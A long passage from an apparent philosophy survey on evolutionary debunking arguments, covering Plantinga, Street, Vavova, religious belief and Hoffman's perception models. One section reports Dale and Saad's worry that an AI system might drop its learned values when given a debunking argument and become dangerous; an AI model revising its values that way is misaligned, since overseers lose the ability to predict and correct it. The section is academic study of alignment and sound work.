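A calculation shows how much difference other evidence could make. Suppose that the probability that a source is reliable starts at Plantinga's 0.41. Someone compares what the source reports with an independent test. If the source is reliable, it agrees with the test 95% of the time, and if it is unreliable, it agrees 50% of the time. Each agreement then multiplies the odds that it is reliable by 0.95/0.50, or 1.9. After ten agreements in a row:

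odds = (0.41/0.59) × 1.9^10 ≈ 0.695 × 613 ≈ 426

probability = 426/427 ≈ 0.998

The probability is 57% after one agreement and 83% after three. Even the probability of about 7 × 10^−59 that Plantinga calculates for a creature with 1,000 independent beliefs would rise above a half after about 210 agreements. People make such comparisons all the time, as when someone sees a cup on the table, reaches for it and feels it where she saw it.

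The order in which a naturalist learns about her origin and makes the checks doesn't matter, since multiplying the same numbers in a different order gives the same result. This matters for Plantinga's reply to Richard Otte, who proposed that she should take her experience into account when she estimates her reliability. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Plantinga answered that she has already acquired a defeater, and that no amount of further experience changes this. But she had most of her experience before she heard the argument, so a fair estimate would have included it from the start.

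### Where Plantinga objects

Plantinga can accept the arithmetic, but he objects to the word "independent". Someone who compares her sight with her touch has to trust her touch, her memory of earlier comparisons, and her reasoning about what it means when the two senses agree. Like the naturalist who goes to MIT to be tested, she relies on the faculties she is trying to check. Plantinga calls such an argument epistemically circular, a term he takes from the philosopher William Alston.

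The objection changes the 50% figure in the calculation. Suppose an unreliable source always shares the test's errors, so that it agrees with the test 95% of the time, just as a reliable source does. Each agreement then multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.95, which is 1, and the probability stays at 0.41 however many checks she makes.

Suppose, as an intermediate case, that if the source is unreliable, there is a 10% chance that the test shares its errors in this way and a 90% chance that it is independent. Ten agreements then raise the probability that the source is reliable from 41% to about 87%. Further agreements hardly raise it, because shared errors would produce them too. Checking is therefore still worthwhile when the test's independence is uncertain, but that doubt limits how much anyone can learn from it.

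We can test a single faculty largely independently by using our other faculties. Vavova notes in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* that we can test our eyes against our ears if we take our ears for granted. If we set aside all the senses at once, we have nothing left to test them with, and we also lose every scientific belief, including the belief that we evolved.

Reid's remark about asking a man whether he is honest holds for a single question, because an honest man and a liar will both answer yes. Cross-examination can help distinguish them, even though every answer comes from the same man, because a liar questioned in detail often contradicts himself or says something that the facts before the court show to be false. A test that uses the thing being tested can therefore be informative, as long as a faulty thing would be more likely to fail it.

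When we check our faculties against each other, they sometimes disagree. Two lines in an optical illusion look unequal, but a ruler shows that they are the same length, even though we read the ruler with the same eyes. Plantinga's tiny probability that our faculties are reliable assumes that each belief is as likely to be false as true, independently of the others. If that were so, we would expect to find such disagreements everywhere. Systematic errors, like those of his imagined tribe that thinks everything is a witch, would survive any amount of checking, but someone who fears them can't use Plantinga's figure, because it assumes that errors are independent. She can still wonder whether she only imagines that her checks agree, but then no check can help, because her doubt covers everything.

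### Trust without argument

In an essay described in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Michael Bergmann argues that a naturalist may not need any check on whether our faculties are reliable. He takes from Reid the idea that some beliefs, including many common-sense ones, are justified without being inferred from anything else. He counts the belief that our faculties are reliable among them. If he is right, rationality doesn't require a person to give a non-circular argument for her own reliability.

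Plantinga, who also follows Reid here, agrees with nearly all of this, but replies that a belief of this kind can still have a defeater. He calls the naturalist's defeater "purely alethic", meaning that it counts against the belief insofar as the naturalist is aiming only at the truth. For example, a sick woman's confidence that she will recover may be natural and good for her, but if she learns that few people survive her illness, she has a purely alethic defeater for that belief.

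Bergmann's reply explains how a person may start out trusting her faculties, but it doesn't show that nothing could undermine that trust. It does help the case for checking them, because if she may trust her senses at the start, she may count their record as evidence. The naturalist then has evidence about her reliability besides her origin. Plantinga needs a reason why the evidence about her origin should cancel the rest, and the analogies with instruments don't supply one.

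White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, opposes a common account of when we may trust appearances. On that account, if it appears to someone that there is a table in front of her, she may believe that there is, provided she has no reason to suspect an illusion. White argues that she also needs independent justification for rejecting the possibility that there only appears to be a table. One of his arguments relies on the principle that a hypothesis doesn't become less probable when things turn out exactly as it predicts. Everything would seem in order to a creature whose false beliefs fitted together perfectly, so the fact that everything seems in order to us is no evidence that we are not such creatures.

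White's requirement leads to general scepticism only if the justification for dismissing such possibilities has to come from evidence. A person might instead be entitled to dismiss them before she has any evidence. Bergmann's naturalist could say this about the possibility that her faculties are unreliable, but she would be starting with an assumption she couldn't defend to someone who rejected it.

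Dogramaci thinks that circularity here "can be both unavoidable and unthreatening". He uses the philosopher Joshua Schechter's distinction between how a method works and how we came to have it. Roughly, perception works because objects cause our perceptions of them. We have to use perception to discover this, and if we couldn't already trust it, we would have no explanation of why it works. Most people don't think this makes the science of vision worthless. But the explanation can't persuade anyone who has stopped trusting perception altogether.

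### Evidence of error and absence of proof

Explaining where a belief came from can support it as well as discredit it. White (2010) begins *You just believe that because* with someone who believes that Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. A causal explanation undermines a belief only if something is wrong with the cause, or if people aren't entitled to keep beliefs whose causes they can't independently show to be good.

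Vavova separates these two kinds of challenge. One depends on the principle that a person can't rationally keep a belief if she has good reason to think it mistaken. The other depends on a much more demanding principle, that she can't rationally keep it if she lacks good reason to think it true. A good reason must be independent of what is in question, since otherwise anyone could answer any challenge by repeating the challenged belief. Vavova's *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* gives the example of a customer whose optometrist suspects that he is colour-blind. He can't answer the suspicion by pointing at a chair and saying that it is blue and looks blue to him.

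Vavova argues that nobody can meet the demanding principle for all her beliefs at once, because setting them all aside leaves nothing that could serve as a reason. Facts about evolution then add nothing to the challenge, which would apply to a mind of any origin. The weaker principle lets a person keep her beliefs until there is evidence that they are wrong, so anyone who uses evolution to discredit them has to produce that evidence.

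Evidence that one is probably mistaken always relies on other beliefs. Vavova considers someone who knows nothing about American politics and tries to identify the 19th president by drawing one of 45 names from a hat. His chance of being right is about 2%. He can apparently know this without knowing anything about presidents, but he has to know that there are 45 candidates and that nothing connects his draw with who held the office. If he had no idea whether something guided his hand to the right name, he couldn't say that he was probably wrong. Vavova concludes that nobody can learn from a completely neutral position that she is likely to be mistaken. She uses this mainly against evolutionary doubts about morality, but it is a bigger problem for a doubt about everything, because that doubt leaves no other beliefs to rely on.

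Vavova's distinction separates the two versions of Plantinga's first premise. If the probability that her faculties are reliable is inscrutable, the naturalist has no evidence of error and only lacks assurance that she is right, so Plantinga needs something like the demanding principle to show that she should stop trusting them. If the probability is low, she has some evidence of error, but she has to rely on her own reasoning about materialism, belief and probability to see that it is low.

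Plantinga can answer that he doesn't doubt his own reasoning. He starts from the naturalist's commitments and tries to show that she can't hold them together. That is a legitimate way to argue, and he doesn't contradict himself by using reason to do it. But she has to find the argument convincing by her own standards. If she may trust herself to follow an abstract argument about how brain states get their content, she may also trust herself to notice that her eyes and hands usually agree about cups. Without any trust in herself, she has no reason to accept the argument. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that the case against reason weakens its own authority as much as it weakens reason's, until neither has any left.

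This doesn't let the naturalist ignore the argument. In *Why undermining evolutionary debunkers is not enough*, del Rio (2021) points out that a person who suspends judgment on one premise of a valid argument and believes the others generally can't rationally deny its conclusion. He is writing about morality, but the point is logical. A naturalist who says only that Plantinga hasn't proved his first premise, and accepts the remaining steps, isn't entitled to be sure that her naturalism is rational. She needs a positive reason to reject one of the steps. The evidence that Plantinga leaves out gives her a reason to reject the second, that a low or unknown probability is enough for a defeater.

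### Examining a mind with itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, took up the general problem in a 2008 essay, "Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom", asking what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past, preferring simple explanations, or trusting one's brain. He answered that a person should examine her mind as critically as she can with the mind she has now, because she has no other. He thought this differed from ordinary circular argument because it leaves every belief and method open to question. By contrast, someone who says that a book is infallible because the book says so has exempted it from examination.

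Yudkowsky saw that a bad method can also be justified by its own standards, so such a justification doesn't prove that a method is good. He imagined minds that expect frequent events to stop happening. If someone points out that this approach has always failed them, they take its failures as a reason to expect success next time. He replied that natural selection would have quickly eliminated such minds, but this reply relies on what we have learned by our own methods. He accepted that, and saw nothing to recommend refusing to use one's best methods.

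A person can have limited doubts about her own reasoning without undermining those doubts. Suppose she follows an argument that her reasoning goes wrong 30% of the time. She should apply this to the argument itself, and might give it about a 70% chance of being right, which is still a good reason to be more careful. But an argument that her reasoning is no better than guesswork undermines itself, because if its conclusion is true, she has no reason to think she followed it correctly.

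The most extreme doubter doesn't need an argument. She can ask how we know that we aren't wrong about everything, and reject any answer that uses our faculties. She doesn't contradict herself, because she claims nothing. Every answer uses our faculties, so none will satisfy her, but her question isn't evidence that anyone is wrong.

### Whether believing in God helps

A person who believes in God faces the same question. She may argue that God made her mind and would not deceive her, but she needs that mind to believe in God and to work out what God would do. Descartes faced this problem when he used what he clearly perceived to argue that God exists, then used God to guarantee that what he clearly perceived was true. Fitelson and Sober conclude that neither the theist nor the naturalist can refute global scepticism without assuming what is at issue. According to Notre Dame Philosophical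 Reviews, Ernest Sosa, another contributor to *Naturalism Defeated?*, also held that this circularity is not unique to naturalism.

Plantinga replied to Sosa that the naturalist can easily tell a story on which her faculties are reliable, but that the story doesn't remove her defeater. In his view, the theist never acquires this defeater, because her account of where her mind came from leads her to expect that it works. This would be a real advantage if his first premise were true, because the theist's beliefs would support each other, while the naturalist's belief about her origin would count against her trust in her mind.

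But the theist's advantage lies in how well her beliefs fit together, and she has it only if she trusts her faculties. Plantinga's own standard for doubt also creates a problem for her. He says that a person has a defeater if she has considered the story about the scientists from Alpha Centauri and can't say how probable it is. The theist can consider a version in which the scientists have given her a false belief in a truthful God. If she says this is very improbable because God would not allow it, she relies on the belief the scientists may have given her. If she may dismiss the story because she has no evidence for it and her faculties seem to work well, a naturalist may dismiss it for the same reasons.

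## Which subjects the doubt reaches, 2006 to 2026

A doubt about the whole mind is hard to support, because it discredits any evidence offered for it. But someone who doubts only her moral beliefs can still use her eyes, her memory and the theory of evolution to find out where those beliefs came from. Fitelson and Sober divided beliefs by subject in 1998, mainly to criticise Plantinga. Later philosophers took one subject at a time and asked whether evolution supports people's beliefs about it.

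### A test for each subject

Wilkins and Griffiths propose a test they call the "Milvian bridge", after the battle Constantine won in 312. Tradition held that he won because his Christian beliefs were true and his opponents' pagan beliefs were false. A class of beliefs passes the test if their truth similarly explains why holding them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. If the beliefs would have helped just as much had they been false, they fail, and evolution is an off-track process for that subject, in Kahane's sense.

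Everyday beliefs about physical things survive the doubt. If a thirsty woman believes that there is a stream behind the hill and walks there, she gets water only if the stream exists, so an explanation of why such beliefs helped has to mention streams. The beliefs needn't use the concepts of physics. The physicist Arthur Eddington contrasted the solid table of common sense with the scientific one, which is mostly empty space, but Wilkins and Griffiths see no reason to call the everyday table an illusion. They think many ways of classifying things are useful, and that they are useful because real differences constrain them.

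Evolution supports scientific beliefs only indirectly, since our ancestors did not leave more children by being right about quantum particles. But scientists defend their results and methods with data and arguments that others can check using ordinary perception and reasoning. If evolution gives us reason to trust those faculties, it also gives us some reason to trust whatever survives their scrutiny, including discoveries about their own faults, such as visual illusions. This support is stronger for theories that predict instrument readings, which are checked constantly, than for theories that are rarely checked or have no observable consequences to check.

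Sandy Boucher objected in the journal *Synthese* in 2020 that a system whose function is to track the truth may still do it badly. Many things in biology usually fail at their function, such as sperm cells, very few of which ever fertilise an egg. The animal that flees from every rustle may likewise track the truth as well as its resources allow and still be wrong most of the time. Passing the test therefore shows that truth made a difference to survival, but not that most of the beliefs are true. To show that, we also need to know how much harm errors do and how hard they are to avoid. This is easy to show for beliefs about the positions of nearby objects, since almost any error leads to a collision or a missed meal. It is harder for beliefs about other people's intentions, where too much suspicion may do less harm than too little.

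### Street's dilemma

Darwin saw that evolution might not have made our moral beliefs reliable. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he wrote that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers". Wilkins and Griffiths use the term "Milvian bridge" for a link between the truth of beliefs and their evolutionary success. They conclude that morality has no such link, because evolutionary explanations of moral beliefs don't depend on our ancestors having benefited from detecting moral facts.

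Street (2006) made the best-known argument of this kind in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She argues against realism about value, the view that some truths about what is good or right, or about what we have reason to do, don't depend on anyone's attitudes. For a realist, cruelty would be wrong even if everyone still approved of it after careful reflection.

Street's argument starts from the claim that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Almost everywhere, people think they should protect their own lives, do more for their children than for strangers, and return kindness. Hardly anyone thinks kindness is a reason to do harm in return, and creatures with such reversed values would have left few descendants. In Street's account, selection shaped simple tendencies, like a bird's urge to feed its young, rather than ready-made moral judgments. Along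 with culture and reasoning, these tendencies influence what people judge on reflection. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't their own, our considered views about killing children would probably be different. She presents these evolutionary claims as partly speculative, and her conclusion as conditional on them.

Realists then have to say whether the pressures that shaped our values had any relation to the independent truths about value.

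A realist about value may say that selection's influence on our value judgments had no relation to the truth about value. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. There are a great many possible systems of values, so most of our value judgments would probably be wrong. The realist may reply that people can correct their values by thinking critically about them. Street answers that such thinking always tests some value judgments against others. If selection distorted all the judgments people started with, the ones they use as tests are distorted too.

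If instead there was a relation, the obvious proposal is that ancestors who recognised truths about value did better than those who didn't. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. On the rival "adaptive link" account, valuing their children made our ancestors look after them, and so leave more descendants, whether or not children have any independent value. The judgment links a situation to a useful response, like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface.

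Street thinks the adaptive link account is clearly better than the tracking account. It assumes less, since it doesn't rely on independent truths about value. It is also easier to understand. Someone who fails to notice a predator can be eaten, but it is unclear how failing to notice a moral truth would harm anyone's chances of reproducing. The adaptive link account also explains more, such as why people tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, although many now think this unjustified. It predicts this tendency because favouring the group helped relatives and people likely to return favours. The tracking account can't explain the tendency as the recognition of a moral truth.

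Some realists hold that moral facts are natural facts, perhaps facts about well-being, and that animals could certainly have tracked these. Street replies that realists must still use the same evolved judgments to work out which natural facts are the moral ones. Others might say that moral insight is a by-product of some other ability, as skill in astrophysics is. Street answers that such a specialised ability is no more likely than the eye to have arisen by accident. This comparison is fair if moral insight is a special sense, but less convincing if it is ordinary reasoning applied to questions of value. That reasoning would still need starting premises, however.

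Street escapes the dilemma by giving up realism. She suggests that truths about value depend on our attitudes, for example on which of our judgments would survive if we tested them all against each other. If so, it is no coincidence that evolved people are often right about value, though they can still make mistakes. A man who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong if he would abandon this view after thinking it through. The dilemma therefore forces a choice between realism and confidence in our moral judgments, but it doesn't force anyone to give up morality.

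### Starting points that happen to be true

The main realist reply is that beliefs and truths can match without either causing the other, if some third thing explains both. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, agrees that realists must explain why our beliefs about value correlate with independent truths. He calls his explanation a pre-established harmony. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favoured beliefs that led people to promote survival, so the things people came to believe were good tend to be good, although none of our ancestors had to detect their goodness. On this account, evolution gave us roughly correct starting points, and reflection can improve on them.

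Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, defends realism by arguing that realists can safely accept one side of Street's dilemma if a certain claim about value is true, and the other side if it is false. In Enoch's example, the claim would be that survival is good. If it is, evolution pushed us towards the truth. If it isn't, our values are probably badly mistaken, and realists should accept that. Skarsaune concludes that the dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had.

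Street thinks this kind of reply begs the question, because selection would have produced the belief that survival is good whether or not it was true. Darwin's hive-bee people could argue in the same way that killing brothers is good, and that evolution luckily led them to think so. Suppose 1,000 species have different but equally coherent values, at most one set is correct, and each species defends its own values this way. At least 999 of them will reach a false conclusion. In later work, Street compared the realist to someone who insists she has won the lottery and supports the claim only by repeating it.

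Erik Wielenberg has defended Enoch's reply by arguing that it only has to answer an objection to beliefs people already hold, not supply new evidence for them. This fairly describes what the reply can do, but the reply won't help anyone who has started to doubt whether survival is good.

The lottery comparison treats every coherent set of values as about equally likely to be correct, much as Plantinga gave every belief an even chance of being true. Vavova's point about evidence of error is a problem for this assumption. If we set aside everything we believe about value, we have no idea how likely it is that killing brothers is a duty, and if we keep even a few beliefs, such as that pain is bad, our values don't look wildly wrong. Street has shown that, for a realist, the evolutionary history of our moral beliefs doesn't support them as it supports beliefs about streams, but she hasn't shown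 that they are probably false.

### Whether perception is any better off

Dogramaci denies even this difference. He argues that if evolution explains why our perception is reliable, it explains equally well why our basic moral beliefs are. He imagines creatures that will survive only if they can get into a cave blocked by a boulder. In the first case, the boulder moves whenever a creature says "open sesame". In the second, a traffic light on the boulder shows red, yellow or green, and the creature has to name the colour. Selection would produce successful signals in both cases. The creatures need a mechanism that responds to colours for the traffic light, but an inborn tendency to say the same thing every time is enough for the password. Dogramaci compares this tendency to basic moral beliefs, such as the belief that people ought to care for their children, because he takes basic moral truths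 to be the same at all times.

A signal can succeed without being true, so Dogramaci relies on a view about meaning to connect the two. He argues that what a signal represents depends on the conditions in which it succeeds. If saying "red" opened the cave when the light was green, "red" would mean green. On this view, successful signals must be mostly accurate, and he thinks the same applies to moral beliefs.

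He admits that this explanation is circular, since it assumes that there are moral truths and that our moral beliefs are about them. But he points out that the explanation of colour vision also assumes that things have colours and that our colour beliefs are about them, and he considers the circularity harmless in both cases. He suggests that perception seems to have an advantage only because we describe it differently. There are too many colours, shapes and sounds to list the right response to each, so people say that selection favoured "true" perceptions, whereas basic moral beliefs are few enough to list without using that word.

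But Dogramaci's two cases differ. A creature that says "red" to a green light stays outside, so if many creatures get in under changing lights, that is evidence that they respond to the colour. The password works every time, so its success doesn't show that it represents anything. His view of meaning is also a problem for realists. If success determines what moral beliefs mean, the hive-bee people's beliefs about their brothers would apparently be true too. Either they mean something different by "duty", or moral truth varies with a species' way of life, which is close to Street's own conclusion. Dogramaci avoids this by assuming, without argument, that any species as intelligent and social as ours would share our basic moral beliefs if it had enough food and security.

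### Religious belief

On some evolutionary theories, religious belief spread because it helped groups cooperate, or because sincere devotion is hard to fake and so shows commitment to a community. On others, it is a by-product of a tendency to see someone's intentions behind events. That tendency would have been useful even if it was often wrong, like a bird's habit of fleeing from harmless birds that look like hawks. Wilkins and Griffiths point out that none of these theories explains the beliefs by their truth, so religion fails the test. They add that few believers would accept a reply like Street's, on which religious truth doesn't depend on what exists outside human minds. Their argument doesn't affect any good independent reasons there may be for religious belief.

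Hans Van Eyghen debates this verdict with Bennett in a joint article, arguing that some religious beliefs pass. He borrows William Alston's idea that mystical experiences provide a map of a spiritual environment. If there is a loving God, people with a roughly accurate idea of God can interact with him more successfully. This makes them less self-centred and improves their relationships, which helps them survive. Van Eyghen thinks existing theories are too narrow to rule this out, because they explain why people believe in gods but not why they form beliefs about a God who guides their lives.

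Christopher Bennett replies that a person who fails to see a lion may die before having children, whereas worshipping the wrong god has no such effect. To test whether true religious beliefs improve survival, researchers would have to know which beliefs are true and compare the people who hold them with everyone else. Buddhists, Hindus and Christians all flourish, although their beliefs contradict each other.

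Van Eyghen limits his claim to broad beliefs, such as that a loving God exists, and gives up specific ones, such as that Jesus was the son of God. Different religions might then describe the same reality in different terms. He says there isn't enough evidence for the objection that believers benefit only from the company and family ties that religion brings. Bennett objects that Van Eyghen still has to assume that God exists and wants people to flourish, just as Enoch assumes that survival is good, and adds that nobody could build a religion from such broad beliefs alone.

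Bennett's argument is stronger. Van Eyghen describes how true religious beliefs could have helped people survive, but the test requires that their truth actually explain the benefit. Companionship and family ties would explain why members of rival religions benefit, and we already know that both exist. If the evidence is too weak to attribute the whole benefit to them, it is also too weak to attribute part of it to God.

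### Beliefs about ultimate reality

Plantinga's argument has a narrower version that applies only to metaphysical beliefs, meaning beliefs about what ultimately exists:

1. If naturalism and evolution are true, there is no reason to expect our metaphysical beliefs to be reliable.
2. Someone who sees this has a defeater for her metaphysical beliefs, unless she has other support for them.
3. Naturalism is a metaphysical belief.

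So a naturalist who accepts evolution has a reason to doubt naturalism.

This version is much easier to defend than the original. It is compatible with people being right about tigers and acting on the content of their beliefs, so most replies to Plantinga's stories don't affect it. Like Darwin's doubt, it concerns grand conclusions about the universe. It doesn't undermine itself as a doubt about everything does, although its first step is partly philosophical and should perhaps be held with some caution.

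A naturalist can answer that science has explained a great deal without mentioning gods, and that science passes the test indirectly. This gives her some evidence for naturalism. But no observation directly checks the step from "science hasn't needed God" to "there is nothing like God", so her belief is less protected than the science she bases it on. If she gives up naturalism for this reason, she can still accept evolution and the rest of science.

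The argument doesn't favour theism either. Belief in God is also a metaphysical belief, and a theist who relies on God to guarantee that belief argues in a circle, as Descartes did. The reasonable response for both sides is to be less confident.

### Values learned from people

These doubts about moral beliefs have a practical consequence for AI developers, who face the alignment problem of getting their systems to act on suitable values. A common proposal is to align AI with human preferences. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that some of those preferences may be products of selection that don't track moral truth. Philosophers have made this case against the desire for retribution, selfishness and favouring our own species. Dale and Saad add a possible bias against digital minds. If people have this bias only because of the kinds of partners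 their ancestors could cooperate with, it is not evidence about whether digital minds matter morally.

A system that learns from human judgments will tend to learn such biases too. Averaging more people's judgments reduces errors that differ from person to person, but not a bias they all share. The problem also remains under antirealism. Dale and Saad give the example of someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong. If that person would drop the belief after learning how it evolved, then on a view like Street's the belief is mistaken, and so is a system that copies it.

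Developers could try to teach a system how to handle debunking arguments, but Dale and Saad find problems with each of the usual methods. Experts disagree about these arguments, so it is unclear whom a system should learn to imitate. A system that infers people's values from their behaviour may still abandon those values when given a debunking argument. Training on human feedback works best where people can easily recognise a good answer, and Dale and Saad think it would be foolhardy to base an important decision on how an adult with no special training responds to a debunking argument.

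Dale and Saad also worry about systems that are too easily persuaded. A system that learned to reject prejudice against outsiders because that prejudice has tribal origins might go on to reject the importance of friends and family for the same reason. They think it is safer for AI to revise its values too little than too much, because responding wrongly to a debunking argument could make a safe system dangerous, while responding correctly wouldn't make a dangerous system safe. They recommend systems that keep their values by default, let people correct them, and perhaps ask for approval before taking any high-stakes action. They also suggest giving power to a "parliament" of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed.

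These precautions would make sudden changes less likely, but they would also preserve any errors the systems had already learned from people. Human overseers might well share the bias that caused those errors, and they could correct only the ones they recognised.

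## Does selection favour accurate perception? Models from 2010 to 2026

Most of the philosophers in this dispute offered no model of which minds would leave the most descendants, as Marques Segundo complained. Cognitive scientists have built such models for perception, the source of the beliefs that best survive debunking arguments. One of them, Donald Hoffman of the University of California, Irvine, denies that selection favoured seeing streams and tigers where they are. He and his colleagues have used evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of competition between inherited strategies, to argue that accurate perception tends to die out.

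### Perception as an interface

Most vision scientists think that people normally perceive the shapes, positions and movements of medium-sized objects roughly correctly, even though we can't see ultraviolet light and illusions can fool us. Such perception is called veridical, meaning that it preserves real differences and relations in the world.

Hoffman's alternative, the interface theory of perception, compares what we see to a computer desktop. A document's icon may be blue and sit in a corner of the screen, but the document itself is neither blue nor in a corner. The icon helps the user by hiding the computer's circuits. Hoffman thinks that selection gave each species its own icons, and that ours include physical objects and even space and time. In *The Interface Theory of Perception*, he claims that perceptions tuned to fitness generally drive accurate perceptions of equal complexity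 to extinction.

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, illustrate the difference with a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. A frog with veridical perception would sort pools by saltiness, so the freshest and the saltiest would look different. An interface frog would sort pools by how good they are for eggs, so the freshest and the saltiest would look the same, because eggs die in both. Each frog has an encoding, which is a fixed way of sorting states of the world into internal states. The dispute is about which encodings selection favours.

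### Simulated foragers

Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, tested perceptual encodings in a simulated competition for food. In the simplest game, two agents choose among three territories, each holding between 1 and 100 units of food. One agent picks first, and the other picks from the remaining two. An agent's fitness is what it gets from its territory minus a penalty for the information it used.

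A "truth" agent sees exactly how much food each territory has. A "simple" agent sees green if the amount is above some boundary and red if it isn't, and picks a green territory if there is one. Seeing less takes less time, so the simple agent always picks first when the two compete. With the boundary at 58, the paper's formulas give the simple agent about 69.7 units on average and the truth agent about 55.1, even if nothing is subtracted for the information each agent uses. The truth agent loses because it picks second, and it would average 75.5 if it picked first. The simple agent's perceptions are also accurate, though less detailed, since every green territory has more food than every red one.

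Mark and colleagues therefore added a game in which more isn't always better. A territory is worth most if it holds 50 units, and its value falls along a bell curve on either side. Truth agents again see exact amounts. "Critical realist" agents sort the amounts into three categories that keep their natural order, such as low, medium and high. Interface agents also use three categories, but can put very low and very high amounts in the same one, because both are worth little.

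This table gives the average payoff of each kind of agent when it meets an interface agent. In the last column, each bit of information reduces the payoff of all three kinds of agent by the same amount, set so that the truth agent loses 10% of its average payoff.

| Strategy | Free information | Costly information |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 64.5 | 58.0 |
| Interface | 61.8 | 61.4 |
| Critical realist | 59.1 | 58.7 |

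Truth agents do best against every opponent when information uses up none of their payoff. Once it uses up more than about 4.3%, interface agents drive out the other two types. With 30 territories the threshold falls to 2.8%, and with 30 different resources in each of three territories it falls to 0.5%.

These thresholds depend heavily on what the truth agent is penalized for. Mark and colleagues penalize it for seeing three exact amounts and for storing a separate value for each of the 100 possible amounts. By their formula, storage makes up more than three quarters of the total penalty. An animal that knew only that about 50 units is best, and that territories get worse the further they are from that amount, could see the exact amounts without storing the list.

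The comparison between the interface agent and the critical realist is better evidence for Hoffman, because the interface agent does better even though both have three categories and incur the same penalty. So if a creature can distinguish only a few things and has a single use for them, an encoding that ignores their natural order can make it fitter than one that preserves that order. Mark and colleagues concluded from their simulations that selection can, but does not always, drive accurate perception to extinction.

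### The "Fitness Beats Truth" theorem

The stronger claim rests on a 2020 theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues. Their model leaves out the resources an animal uses to gather information. The world can be in many states, each with a fitness value for the animal. The animal never observes the state directly. It has a limited number of percepts, and several states can produce the same one. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each state, given the percept and how common each state is.

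Two animals with the same percepts and the same probabilities then choose in different ways. For each option, the "truth" animal finds the single likeliest state, and it takes the option whose likeliest state is worth most. The "fitness-only" animal calculates the average payoff of each option:

F(x) = sum over all states w of P(w given x) × f(w)

Here x is the percept that the option produces, and f(w) is the fitness value of state w. The animal takes the option with the highest average.

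Suppose one option has a 40% chance of being in a state worth 10 and a 30% chance of being in each of two states worth nothing. A second option is certain to be worth 5. The truth animal takes the first option because its most likely state is worth 10, and gets 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average. The fitness-only animal takes the second and gets 5.

Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods, worth 20, 4 and 3. One stimulus comes from these foods with probabilities 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13 respectively, so its most likely source is worth 4 and its average value is about 5.2. A second stimulus has probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. Its most likely source is worth 3, but its average value is 6.6 because the best food is more likely. The truth animal judges each stimulus by its most likely source, so it always chooses the first, even though the second is worth more on average.

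According to the theorem, if we consider all possible fitness values and all possible prior probabilities of the states, the fitness-only strategy drives the truth strategy to extinction with a probability of at least

(n − 3) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of percepts. That is 50% for five percepts, 80% for 11 and 98% for 101.

The proof has two parts. First, the fitness-only animal chooses the option with the highest average payoff, so its favourite can't be worse than the truth animal's. If the two favourites differ, the fitness-only animal's will almost always be better. Second, Prakash and colleagues estimate how often the favourites are the same. They count n ways of agreeing and divide by the n(n − 1)/2 ways of pairing percepts, which gives 2/(n − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the formula.

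The second part is unsound. The number n(n − 1)/2 counts only pairs of different percepts, so it leaves out the cases of agreement it is supposed to be compared with. Two favourites picked independently at random would agree with a probability of 1/n, which is even lower. But the animals don't pick independently, because they use the same probabilities and fitness values. If each percept can come from only one state, the most likely state is the only possible one, so the two animals always agree, however many percepts they have. The percentages therefore can't hold for every perceptual system. They are most plausible where each percept combines many states with very different fitness values.

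### What the theorem compares

The first part of the proof is correct but unsurprising, since an animal that maximises its average payoff gets the highest average payoff. The truth animal's rule is poor because it ignores every possibility except the most likely one.

Both animals in the theorem perceive the world the same way and assign the same probabilities to its states. The theorem therefore compares two ways of using the same information, and gives no reason to think that less accurate information would be better. The fitness-only animal would do worse if it got the probabilities wrong. If it mistook the 40% chance in the first example for 60%, it would value that option at 6 and wrongly prefer it to a certain 5. An animal can have accurate probabilities and still ignore the most likely state when something else matters more, like the animal that runs from every rustle.

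Prakash and colleagues reply that they gave both animals the same probabilities only so that the strategies could compete directly, and they reject the idea that perception estimates states of the world at all. Selection could give an animal an inherited preference for one percept over another, without the animal calculating anything. Some simple creatures may well work like this.

But an inherited ranking works only as long as the payoffs stay the same. Suppose the season changes, and the state worth 10 is now worth nothing while the two worthless states are worth 9 each. The first option is now worth 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 on average, which is more than the second option's 5. An animal that inherited only a preference for the second option will choose wrongly, while one that knows the probabilities of the three states can work out the new averages. Prakash and colleagues argue that changing payoffs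 make no difference, because the fitness-only strategy has the advantage at every moment. That is true only if the animal keeps recalculating the averages, which requires knowing the probabilities.

They also conclude that we have no logical basis for supposing that the world is really as we see it, three-dimensional and full of coloured, moving objects. But the theorem shows at most that selection for a single payoff doesn't guarantee accuracy, and on Vavova's distinction the lack of a guarantee isn't evidence of error. Their mathematics doesn't assume that space or objects exist, but their evidence that human perception evolved comes from fossils, animals and experiments that people have seen, so this doubt, like other sweeping ones, weakens the evidence it relies on.

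### One perceptual system, many goals

The vision scientist Barton Anderson pointed out in 2015 that an animal that perceives only how good things are has trouble meeting even a single need. If it can't tell too little salt from too much, it may notice that something is wrong but won't know whether to look for salt or avoid it. To correct the problem, it has to perceive the amount of salt as well as the payoff. Dalla Riva discusses this criticism in *Between Interface and Truth*.

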